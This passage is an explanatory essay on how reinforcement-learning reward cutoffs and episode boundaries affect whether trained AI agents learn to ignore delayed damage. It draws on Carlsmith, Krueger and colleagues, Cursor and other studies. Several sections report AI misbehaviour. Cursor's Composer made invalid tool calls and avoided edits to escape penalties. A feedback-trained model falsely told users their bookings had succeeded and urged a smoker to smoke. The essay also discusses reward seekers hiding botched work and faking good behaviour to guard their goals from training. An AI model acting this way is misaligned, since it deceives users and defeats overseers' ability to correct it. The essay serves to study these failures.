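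The third treatment is a penalty that grows with length. DAPO subtracts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then increases the penalty steadily to 1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. This 3-point gain and the 6-point gain from masking don't show which technique works better, because DAPO added its techniques one after another and each gain had a different starting point.

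Masking can leave a harmful action uncorrected. Suppose a coding agent deletes a backup at token 500 and reaches the cap at token 20,000. Masking removes the update for the whole run, so training neither discourages the deletion nor reinforces the useful work around it. A score of 0 would usually discourage both. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the learner could instead use a critic's estimate of the reward the run would have earned if it had continued, but GRPO has no critic.

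### Turns and training lengths

An agent that uses tools works in turns, in which it writes text, calls a tool and reads the result. Verma stresses that training should mask the tool's output and update the model only on tokens the model wrote. If the agent deletes a file and a tool's output later shows that the file is missing, the agent can react in its next turn, but the output is not a penalty. Training penalizes the deletion only if it lowers the agent's score.

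Some developers discount by turn. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In each training run, the model wrote a kernel, received test results and timings, and revised its work, for a total of four turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program. The reward for a turn was its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns:

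$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

With a discount of 0.4 per turn, a score counts at 40% of its value for an action one turn earlier, 16% for one two turns earlier and 6.4% for one three turns earlier. An action that gains 1 point now and loses 10 points three turns later therefore comes out ahead, because the loss counts as only 0.64 points. ProCredit used a much milder discount of 0.95 per turn.

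Baronio and colleagues wanted to credit early work that led to a good kernel later. Giving each turn only its own score did not do this, and giving every turn the best score of the run ignored what each turn had contributed. They tried γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, with either the sum or the maximum of the discounted scores. Of these, the sum with γ = 0.4 led to the most improvement when the model had eight turns in testing, so they used that setting for the final training run.

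A turn can be very long, so even with this steep discount, consequences tens of thousands of tokens later can still count. The table lists some lengths that developers and researchers have disclosed.

| Training set-up | Length of an episode |
|---|---|
| Maths, He and colleagues | up to about 8,000 tokens at first, then 16,000 |
| Maths, *DAPO* | up to 20,480 tokens |
| Maths, Qi and colleagues | up to 24,000 tokens |
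| Sudoku, Venkatraman and colleagues | up to 32,768 tokens |
| GPU kernels, Baronio and colleagues | four turns, each up to about 16,000 tokens and later 22,000 |
| Software repair, reported by Zhang | about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on average |

According to Zhang, agents usually take 10 to more than 100 turns, and their totals routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. These figures don't convert directly into hours. A model that wrote all 131,000 tokens itself at 50 tokens per second would need about 44 minutes, plus the time its tools took to run.

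Public statements about clock time are vaguer. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that developers weren't going to train on year-long runs and suggested that training might cover "a week or a month at most". The written summary by the host, Rob Wiblin, is more definite. It leaves out the month and has Shah saying that "for now, we're running it over a week at most". Shah was loosely guessing about future training, and he said that he wasn't speaking for Google. He also made the remark a year ago, on 4 December 2025. It therefore doesn't establish how long any company's training episodes last.

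OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) says that the actions of long-running models "may unfold autonomously over hours, days, or even weeks". This doesn't contradict him, because it describes models at work rather than in training. A model can work for much longer than any episode it trained on, as the Hopper robot did. OpenAI says it trained the model in question for long-running tasks, and later trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, but it doesn't say how long those runs were.

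### Passing the tests, corrupting the data

Suppose a coding agent has to change how a program saves customer records. It works for 64 turns and declares the task finished. The tests run a few minutes later and pass, so the agent scores 1. A week later, a scheduled clean-up job misreads the new format and overwrites some of the records.

The corruption happens after the reward cutoff, so the return doesn't include it. Setting γ and λ to 1 doesn't help, because they only determine how the score of 1 reaches earlier tokens. With both at 1, the faulty line of code gets full credit for passing the tests, even if the agent wrote it in its first turn.

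Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this task under GRPO. Four are careless and will corrupt the data. The other four are careful and check how other programs use the records, which takes more tokens, so two of them hit the length cap. The table shows the advantage of each kind of attempt, depending on what the tests cover and how training treats the truncated attempts.

| Tests and treatment of truncated attempts | Four careless | Two careful, finished | Two careful, truncated |
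|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, score of 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Original tests, masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests that include the clean-up job, score of 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Tests that include the clean-up job, masked | −0.71 | +1.41 | 0 |

(Here masking also leaves the truncated attempts out of the group average.)

With the original tests, training favours carelessness if truncated attempts score 0. Careless and careful attempts get the same score on the tests, but two of the careful ones exceed the length cap and get 0 instead. Masking the truncated attempts removes that penalty, but the six remaining attempts all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group.

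Including the clean-up job in the tests reverses the preference. The grader can run the job immediately on a copy of the data, and this exposes the fault a week before any real records would have been lost. The reward cutoff stays where it was, but the tests now cover a consequence that would otherwise fall after it.

The grader could also wait eight days and then check the live records. The careless attempts would again score 0, and the wait wouldn't weaken the penalty even if γ were below 1, because the agent takes no steps during it. But if the grader only reran the original tests after the wait, the careless attempts would still score 1.

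## Can consequences outside an episode still influence training?

The corrupted customer records appear too late to change the coding agent's score. They could still affect training indirectly, by lowering the score of a later episode or by leading the developer to drop or retrain the model. Training may therefore respond to consequences over a longer period than the one the designer calls an episode.

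### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls these two periods the intuitive episode and the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that the designer rewards at its end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which consequences can still change the updates that training makes. A consequence falls within it only if a later update responds to it. For a training run from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update responds to anything after the run ends, but it can be much shorter.

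In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. Over 100 days, an agent that always takes earns 100 units and one that always gives earns 990. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

Plain policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE push the agent to take the immediate reward rather than leave 10 units for the next episode. Carlsmith reports this result with some doubt. An agent that inherits 10 units gets a high reward whatever it does in that episode, so training might reinforce the habits that led to the inheritance.

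A short calculation removes the doubt for the simplest case. Let $p$ be the probability of giving, and let a single parameter set $p$ through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. REINFORCE changes the parameter by the reward times $(1-p)$ after giving, and by the reward times $-p$ after taking. The average change is then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{after inheriting 10:}\quad & 10\,p(1-p) - 11\,p(1-p) = -p(1-p) \\ \text{after inheriting 0:}\quad & 0 - 1\,p(1-p) = -p(1-p) \end{aligned}$$

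The inherited 10 units cancel out, and training pushes the agent towards taking equally strongly on both kinds of day. A single lucky day can reinforce giving, but over many days the inheritance only adds noise.

Designers can also choose a unit that is too short, for example by treating each next-token prediction in a language model's initial training as an episode. Carlsmith points out that later predictions reuse results the network computed at earlier tokens, so training also shapes the earlier computation to help with later tokens.

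### The objection that the concept is confused

Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a period for which we know "by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about what happens afterwards. In a comment published with Carlsmith's post, a reader calls the concept confused. The reader argues that only events within the episode can change the updates, but that those events may still favour a concern for what happens later. For instance, a developer could reward any behaviour that indicates such a concern. The reader suggests the name "incentivizing episode" and adds that we know for certain only that nothing after training ends exerts any pressure.

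The objection is right about goals. Suppose the inspector who visits at step 80 deducts 10 units for any joint that looks likely to leak later. Training then favours agents that try to prevent leaks at step 100, although no leak at step 100 can change an update. Carlsmith accepts that such cases exist, such as rewarding a model now for actions that seem likely to raise a company's long-term profit, and agrees that it is natural to speak of direct pressure in them. The concept therefore helps us work out which events can affect an update, but not which goals training will favour.

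But the comment is too pessimistic about whether we can know the length of the period. In the giving game, the update rule shows that REINFORCE responds to one day at a time, no matter how long training lasts. We know this from examining the algorithm, which Carlsmith recommends along with running experiments.

Overseers who predict later effects are a borderline case. Carlsmith imagines a human who foresees how many gold coins an action will eventually bring and rewards the model before the coins arrive. If the human's foresight were perfect, the training updates would be the same as if the human had waited. Carlsmith still excludes predicted consequences from the incentivized episode, but notes that short incentivized episodes could in this way produce a system that plans far ahead. When the forecast is wrong, the reward can misstate the damage. An inspector who mistakes a botched joint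 for a sound one deducts nothing, and the leak at step 100 comes too late to change the reward.

### A game against one's past self

Carlsmith's main experimental evidence comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes its own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner wouldn't act on it more often than chance, even with ample training, and "revealed" if it would.

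One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor γ, cooperating is worth $-0.5 + \gamma$, so it is better than defecting only if γ is above one half. The researchers set γ to 0, which removes the next reward from the objective, so the agent should always defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because it meant the learner was responding to a reward it was supposed to ignore.

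Learners trained with plain REINFORCE almost never cooperated, so they passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it compares the learners' latest rewards, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used γ = 0 and the rewards were unchanged, but the learners often cooperated when the population was large and $T$ was small.

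In a second test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. A prediction above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but made the other number easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training kept the predictions near zero, while population-based training could push them above 0.5.

### Why selection brought out cooperation

Krueger and colleagues identify two mechanisms. One is a longer selection period. An agent that cooperates throughout an interval has usually cooperated just before the comparison, so it is compared while benefiting from that cooperation. To isolate this effect, they replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted each learner to maximise its total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

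With population-based training, however, cooperation appeared even at $T = 1$, when selection depends on a single step. The other mechanism, correlation between successive actions, explains this. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with the higher rewards that follow earlier cooperation.

The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the algorithm copies it onto a second agent. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5 but the original earns −0.5. One step later, both earn −0.5, less than the three remaining cooperators, and the algorithm starts to overwrite the two defectors. An agent gains from defecting only when it first switches, which isn't enough for defection to take over.

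Correlation between an agent's successive actions can produce cooperation even without a population. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and at γ = 0 the estimate is the action's average reward so far. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But when an agent mostly repeats its previous action, most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperations follow cooperations and earn 0. With 10% random exploration, three of five runs settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The table suggests that this balance persists because an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting, but repeated defections earn −0.5 and lower it again.

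In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, 10 mostly cooperated. Some runs continued for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, and the cooperation persisted. The agents started with one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5, and their first step followed cooperation. Without these conditions, every agent learned to defect. These counts come from the version posted in September 2020. A figure that Carlsmith reprints from the paper shows two of five runs cooperating instead of three of five, which is unsurprising if about a third of runs cooperate.

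Here, the algorithm responded to a benefit that the objective left out, whereas in earlier examples it failed to detect a harm that the objective counted. The same could happen with post-episode damage. Suppose many maintenance agents each stay in one building for months, and every day's work is a separate episode. If the developer regularly replaces the agents with the lowest daily scores, those that botched pipe work months ago will tend to be replaced, even though each day's return excludes any damage that occurs after that day.

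### Moving learners between environments

This selection works only if an agent stays in the environment its earlier actions affected. Krueger and colleagues therefore tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to a competitor, the next learner in that copy, so cooperation lowers the first learner's rank instead of raising it.

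Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although 10 learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run settled into cooperation. In the maintenance example, sending agents to a different building each day would have the same effect, because an agent that did poor work on a pipe would rarely be there when it leaked.

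It failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each recommendation increased a user's interest in the article's topic. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict users' clicks, and population-based training selected among them by accuracy every 10 steps.

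Over 20 trials, the selected networks became accurate sooner than ordinary ones, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the user base changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. Faster learning doesn't fully explain the extra change, because at accuracies above 60%, the selected networks had caused more change than ordinary ones of equal accuracy, although at low accuracy they had caused less.

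Context swapping had no significant effect on this drift, and it hampered networks trained without selection. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge, so a good recommendation on one may be bad on another. They also stress that the simulation is built so that the site changes its users. The experiment tests whether selection increases that change, and selection did so only when user types started out roughly equally common and loyalty shifted faster than interests.

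### Rewards that cross episodes by design

Recent work on language-model agents sometimes creates an incentive across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model up to three attempts at each task, stopping at the first success. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection, which it could read on the next attempt. Training credited an action in attempt $n$ with its own attempt's return $g^{(n)}$ and a discounted share of the later ones:

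$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}$$

With the usual $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6, success on the next attempt counts at 60% and success on the one after at 36%. An early attempt that fails but yields useful information can therefore earn credit for later success. The table compares this method with the strongest ordinary method tested, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

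| Task | Ordinary training: first attempt, within three | Cross-episode training: first attempt, within three |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6%, 44.1% | 42.4%, 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0%, 55.1% | 44.1%, 74.4% |
| WebShop, simulated shopping | 73.4%, 75.2% | 67.8%, 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, the agent succeeded less often on the first attempt but gained much more on later ones. Raising $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to 0.9 helped in MineSweeper, but 0.6 worked better in the other two tasks, so counting later attempts more heavily didn't always improve the final result.

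*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards each attempt for its improvement on the previous one. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the last attempt's score, so earlier scores cancel out of the objective. However, the credit-assignment formula discounts later improvements by a factor of 0.6 per attempt, so the first score keeps a weight of about 0.4 for actions in that attempt. In WebShop, the trained agent succeeded 66% of the time on its first attempt and 100% by its fifth.

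With these methods, an agent's discoveries in one attempt can affect its reward in later ones, but lasting damage can't. Jiang and colleagues restart every attempt from the same initial state, so a file deleted in the first attempt is back in the second. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which the transcript carries over but the environment resets.

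Damage can carry over between episodes in the training environment of *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), where agents operate mobile phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the system usually returns it to the home screen instead. Changes to files or the clipboard can persist, and no local reset can withdraw a social media post. The developers regard this persistence as useful practice for the real world. In their first experiments, however, they fully reset the phones from time to time because accumulated changes could make tasks trivial.

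If an agent deletes a file needed in a later episode, the score in that later episode falls. Unless the return includes rewards from later episodes, training attributes the low score to the later episode's own actions. Like the inherited 10 units in the giving game, the lower score adds noise to training but doesn't discourage the deletion.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them before deciding which to release. This selection is a slow, coarse version of population-based training. Damage that appears before the decision can affect which checkpoint developers choose, even if it appears too late to affect a reward. If evaluators wait eight days before examining each checkpoint's work, developers may reject a checkpoint whose work often corrupts records a week later and choose one whose work doesn't.

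The effect is usually weak, because selection can use only differences that already exist. Suppose eight checkpoints cause leaks in 20% of buildings on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across checkpoints. If the rates are normally distributed and measured perfectly, picking the best checkpoint would reduce the expected rate to about 17%. If measurement errors were as large as the real differences, the expected rate would be 18%. Training on a reward that penalized leaks could in principle push the rate close to zero.

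Carlsmith likewise expects outer layers of selection, such as researchers choosing among learning algorithms, to be generally much weaker than the training updates. Krueger and colleagues saw strong effects from selection when populations were large and selection was frequent, whereas a company picking a model to release chooses once among a few checkpoints. Damage can't affect that choice if every checkpoint causes it equally or if it appears after the tests end.

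*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that earlier discussions paid too little attention to this kind of selection. Tests outside training can eliminate models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward, but unreliable tests can also favour models that behave well only under inspection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that would give up reward to be chosen for deployment.

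### Learning from users

Some developers train on what happens after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing a suggestion is worth

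$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should show it only if $p$ exceeds 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made, in relative terms.

This reward is fixed once the user accepts a suggestion, so a fault that shows up later doesn't change it. For example, if users accept a type of suggestion 60% of the time, the average reward for showing it is 0.35. If one in ten of the accepted edits causes a failure a week later that does 10 units of harm, the average harm per suggestion shown is 0.6. Training would encourage the suggestion even though it does more harm than good.

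Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from a wider range of user responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that users typically respond within an hour of an edit and that Cursor can release a new checkpoint about every five hours. In a comparative test with users, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. A developer that uses such measures as rewards can penalize damage directly, as long as the user reverses the edit or complains before the data is used for training.

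Frequent updates make it harder to use damage that appears slowly in training. At that pace, evidence that arrives a week after an edit is about a model more than 30 checkpoints old. Waiting a week would count more damage, but Jackson and colleagues want data from the current model or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising. However, they expect agents to work on longer tasks, where users give less frequent but clearer feedback on a complete result.

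Late complaints can also penalise the wrong action. If a user discovers corruption from a week-old edit and complains to the current model, the conversation containing the complaint gets the low score. To penalise the edit instead, the developer would have to trace the corruption back to it.

### Sharing a codebase

A similar problem arises if agents take turns working on one codebase during training and each is rewarded only for its own task. An agent can save time with a hasty change that makes the next agent's work harder. This is the giving game in reverse, with the first agent gaining 1 unit and the next losing 10. Plain policy-gradient training favours the hasty change in this setup.

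Group comparisons can also hide the loss. If every GRPO attempt at the next task starts from the same faulty codebase, a fault that lowers all their scores equally cancels out when the scores are compared, like the leak shared by a whole group in the earlier example.

The developer could instead give every agent the score of the whole project, which would count any damage that appears before the project's final assessment, but not after it. However, the other tasks would add noise to each agent's score. If ten tasks contribute equally variable, independent scores to the total, detecting the effect of one hasty change takes about ten times as many runs as it would if that task's own score included the loss.

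Agents can also influence each other through shared notes without any change to their parameters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a memory store that every running copy of a model can read and edit. A note that recommends skipping the clean-up check might survive because agents that follow it finish sooner, and a later accident would count against the note only if somebody traced it to the note. The essay describes current thinking about such processes as quite speculative.

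### Fixing the failures that developers notice

Late damage may influence training most strongly through the developers. If they discover what corrupted the records, they can add the clean-up job to the tests, and every later training episode that includes those tests will penalise the fault. This can give one accident more influence on the next model than thousands of ordinary runs had on the previous one.

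Jackson and colleagues made two such corrections at Cursor. Composer's training originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This resembles the effect of masking truncated responses. The developers fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, the developers changed the reward to stop the decline.

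Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for models to get away with among real users, because each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for failures that users notice quickly or that show up in routine statistics. But if a fault takes a year to appear, its connection to the agent may not be obvious, and several newer models may already have learned from the same flawed reward.

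Corrections can also replace a visible failure with a less visible one. Suppose a proper repair scores 0, a shortcut that leaks within a month scores 1, and a shortcut that leaks after five years scores 0.9. Training first favours the shortcut that leaks within a month. Once the developers notice that leak and add a penalty of 10 for it, the shortcut that leaks after five years scores highest.

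## Will a trained agent ignore damage that training never penalised?

Training can favour the shortcut that leaks after five years without making the agent indifferent to slow leaks. The return determines which actions training reinforces, but the agent also has knowledge and habits from earlier training, and it may apply what it learned from fast leaks to slow ones.

### How an unpenalised shortcut spreads

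Suppose an agent starts out very reluctant to botch pipes and takes the shortcut only 1% of the time. The shortcut earns 1 unit, the proper repair earns 0, and the leak comes after the reward cutoff. As in the giving game, let a single parameter set the probability $p$ of the shortcut through a sigmoid. With plain REINFORCE and a learning rate of $\eta$, each decision then changes the parameter by $\eta\,p(1-p)$ on average. This is always positive, so the shortcut tends to become more common however reluctant the agent was at first. If the agent starts at probability $p_0$ and $\eta$ is small, the number of decisions before it takes the shortcut half the time is about

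$$N \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, that is about 1,080 decisions from a starting probability of 1%, and about 10,100 from 0.1%. Most of these decisions occur while the agent still rarely takes the shortcut, because it learns what the shortcut earns only by taking it. A low starting probability delays the change, but no penalty counteracts it.

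Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can stop this process early. With the usual penalty, whose coefficient is $\beta$, the odds of the shortcut under the best policy are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the starting odds. If the starting model takes the shortcut 1% of the time, the best policy takes it about 7% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

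If the shortcut and the proper repair earn the same reward, the average change is zero. Training therefore weakens a concern for later damage when acting on it lowers the reward, but has no consistent effect on that concern when the reward stays the same. Careful work often does lower the reward. In the data-corruption example, two of the careful coding attempts scored 0 because they hit the length cap.

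It's also unclear what the updates change inside the agent. They might weaken its concern about leaks, teach it to expect no leaks, or build a habit that applies only to jobs like those in training. All three raise the reward equally but would lead to different behaviour on a new kind of job.

### Why concern might outlast the cutoff

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is pretrained on a great deal of text about slow damage. This text describes burst pipes, lung cancer and corrupted databases, usually as things to avoid. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and some add character training, which aims to give it stable traits such as honesty and care for others. None of this training requires a reward that arrives after the damage.

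An agent can also apply what it learns about fast damage to slow damage. Like the agent without a clock, a maintenance agent learns from the average outcome if it can't tell whether a botched pipe will leak before or after the inspection. If more than one leak in ten starts before the inspection, it avoids every shortcut, including those that cause slow leaks. This protection disappears if the agent learns to tell the two kinds of pipe apart.

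Carlsmith asks more generally whether goals that reach past the incentivized episode arise by default. The main argument that they do is that goals don't normally come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may simply learn the goal of solving it, and that goal doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. A model trained to collect gold coins could learn the goal of collecting them in the current episode or over all time. As long as it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and reward.

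However, training puts no direct pressure on a model to have long-term goals, and penalises them when they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter would score badly, and training would discourage whatever led the model to write it. Developers could create such conflicts deliberately by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalising it for waiting. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training, since a model that understands this might take the coins now to keep its long-term goal.

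The same procedure could make a model more likely to ignore slow damage. A model that gives up reward now so that a pipe will be sound in five years also earns less reward in the episode, so training that removes long-range ambition could also remove concern for long-term damage.

Carlsmith also points out that a model may not measure time as its designers do. It might count tokens, clicks or simulated steps, while an episode in his sense ends at a point in calendar time. A coding agent might learn, for example, that everything has to work within 64 turns. The clean-up job that corrupts the customer records runs a week after the agent finishes, but no turns pass during that week, so a limit counted in turns might not exclude the corruption. Carlsmith takes this mismatch as a reason to expect more goals that extend past the episode.

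Longer episodes may have a similar effect. Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes would be more likely to form goals that extend beyond a month, because it would have had more practice thinking about distant consequences. He describes part of this intuition as very hazy.

These arguments concern how far ahead a model's goals reach, not whether those goals include avoiding damage. A model that wants gold coins over all time might flood a building to get them. Carlsmith notes that if a company rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to bring good results in three years, it may be unable to tell whether those actions will also harm outsiders. Training could then produce a model that plans three years ahead but ignores that harm.

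### Reward now or reward later

Some researchers worry that training will produce a model whose goal is reward itself. How such a model treats a late leak depends on which rewards it pursues. An on-episode reward seeker pursues only the reward that training uses to reinforce its current actions. A beyond-episode reward seeker pursues reward for some larger self, such as every copy of the model that shares its parameters.

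Suppose the inspector visits at step 80 and the pipe leaks at step 100. Neither agent's goal requires it to care about the people who live in the building. The on-episode seeker has no reason to prevent the leak. The beyond-episode seeker has a reason only if the leak would lower some later reward, for example because another copy will be working in the same building, or because the developers would trace the leak and change how they grade. If hiding the botched joint protects later rewards with less effort than repairing it, this agent will hide it.

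Which kind is more likely depends partly on how a model represents itself. Texts about AI usually refer to a model by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and character training may reinforce this. A model that starts to pursue reward might therefore pursue it for all its copies.

If episodes affect one another, training can correct a model that seeks reward beyond the current episode. Suppose a developer trains a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on an earlier task. A beyond-episode seeker might hide the cheating to keep the developer from closing the loophole, and score lower on the report as a result. Repeated low scores could turn it into an on-episode seeker, which is a small change because both pursue reward. It could instead learn goal-guarding, which means behaving as training rewards for now so that training doesn't change its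 goal. If episodes never affect one another, a beyond-episode seeker might survive training without goal-guarding.

Developers may favour goal-guarding models when they choose which to release. A model that wants its copies to earn reward after release has a reason to look good in safety tests, while a model that seeks reward only within the current episode gains nothing from being released. Goals may also change after release, for example through notes that copies leave for each other.

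A tentative 2026 estimate for reward seekers in the near future is 55% on-episode seekers, 25% beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals and 20% beyond-episode seekers that don't. These figures are a personal judgement, based partly on doubts that such models will be good at goal-guarding. They exclude models that mainly follow instructions or mainly care about people, and they don't measure how likely a model is to become a reward seeker.

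### Patience about money

If reward timing set a model's concern for the future directly, one might expect language models to be very impatient, since developers usually grade a response soon after the model finishes it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite. They gave models a standard questionnaire in which people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Researchers usually summarise the answers by a discount rate $k$, where a sum $r$ that arrives after $D$ days is worth

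$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kD}$$

For human participants, the discount rate $k$ was about 0.013, so a sum lost half its value after 77 days. The models' rates were below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human rate, so a sum took more than 200 days to lose half its value. The models' low discount rates more plausibly come from text about money than from rewards that arrived months later.

But the preference changed when the models wrote out their reasoning first. A 4-billion-parameter model became less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

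Another test checked whether models chose sensibly when given a deadline. Across 960 prompts, models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years. If the money has to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum meets the deadline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose sensibly in at least 95% of cases. Some of the smaller Claude models reached that level with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

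The researchers also roughly tripled the relative odds of a long-term answer without retraining the model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. But these experiments concern monetary gains, and a model that would wait a year for a larger payment may still take a shortcut that floods a stranger's house.

### "You can always quit later"

Training on user feedback puts a model's existing tendency to avoid later harm in conflict with an immediate reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. The model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

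The paper illustrates the result with a user who is trying to give up smoking and asks whether to smoke. Before training, the model strongly advises against it. After training, it recommends smoking to a user it can sway, and adds, "You can always quit later". The rating arrives during the conversation, and any lung disease would come decades later.

In one group of tasks, users asked whether to try something harmful and later reported a pleasant experience. Those reports improved the ratings for the rest of the conversation, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In another group, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, which pleased them at once. A real customer would discover the lie only after giving the rating.

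The original model had behaved well in almost all these situations, yet harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. So further training can quickly override a concern learned earlier when acting on it lowers the reward. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect, even when it made up to 75% of the training examples. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes replaced one problem with another. In the booking task, filtering could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

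Williams and colleagues also tried training in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from notes about their character and gave them harmful replies, but still advised everyone else well. It had therefore kept the ability to give good advice, but it is harder to tell whether it had kept any concern for its users, because good advice also earned good ratings from the other 98%.

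Williams and colleagues identify other causes besides users' short-sightedness. Some people like to hear agreement, and some can't see what the model has done. The simulated users also rewarded harmful replies directly, so the study doesn't test a concern that the model could act on without losing reward. The researchers also didn't vary how long users waited before giving a rating.

### When the supervisor is away

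*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses small grid worlds with two scores. The agent receives the visible reward, while a hidden score also counts things the designer cares about but the reward leaves out. In one world, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a hazardous square. The agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the crossing as unsafe either way.

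The first test used four large models without further training. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the goal or what counted as safe. All four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so the supervisor's absence didn't explain the preference. In a box-pushing world that tests whether an agent avoids irreversible moves, the models' hidden scores were 6 to 10 points below their visible scores.

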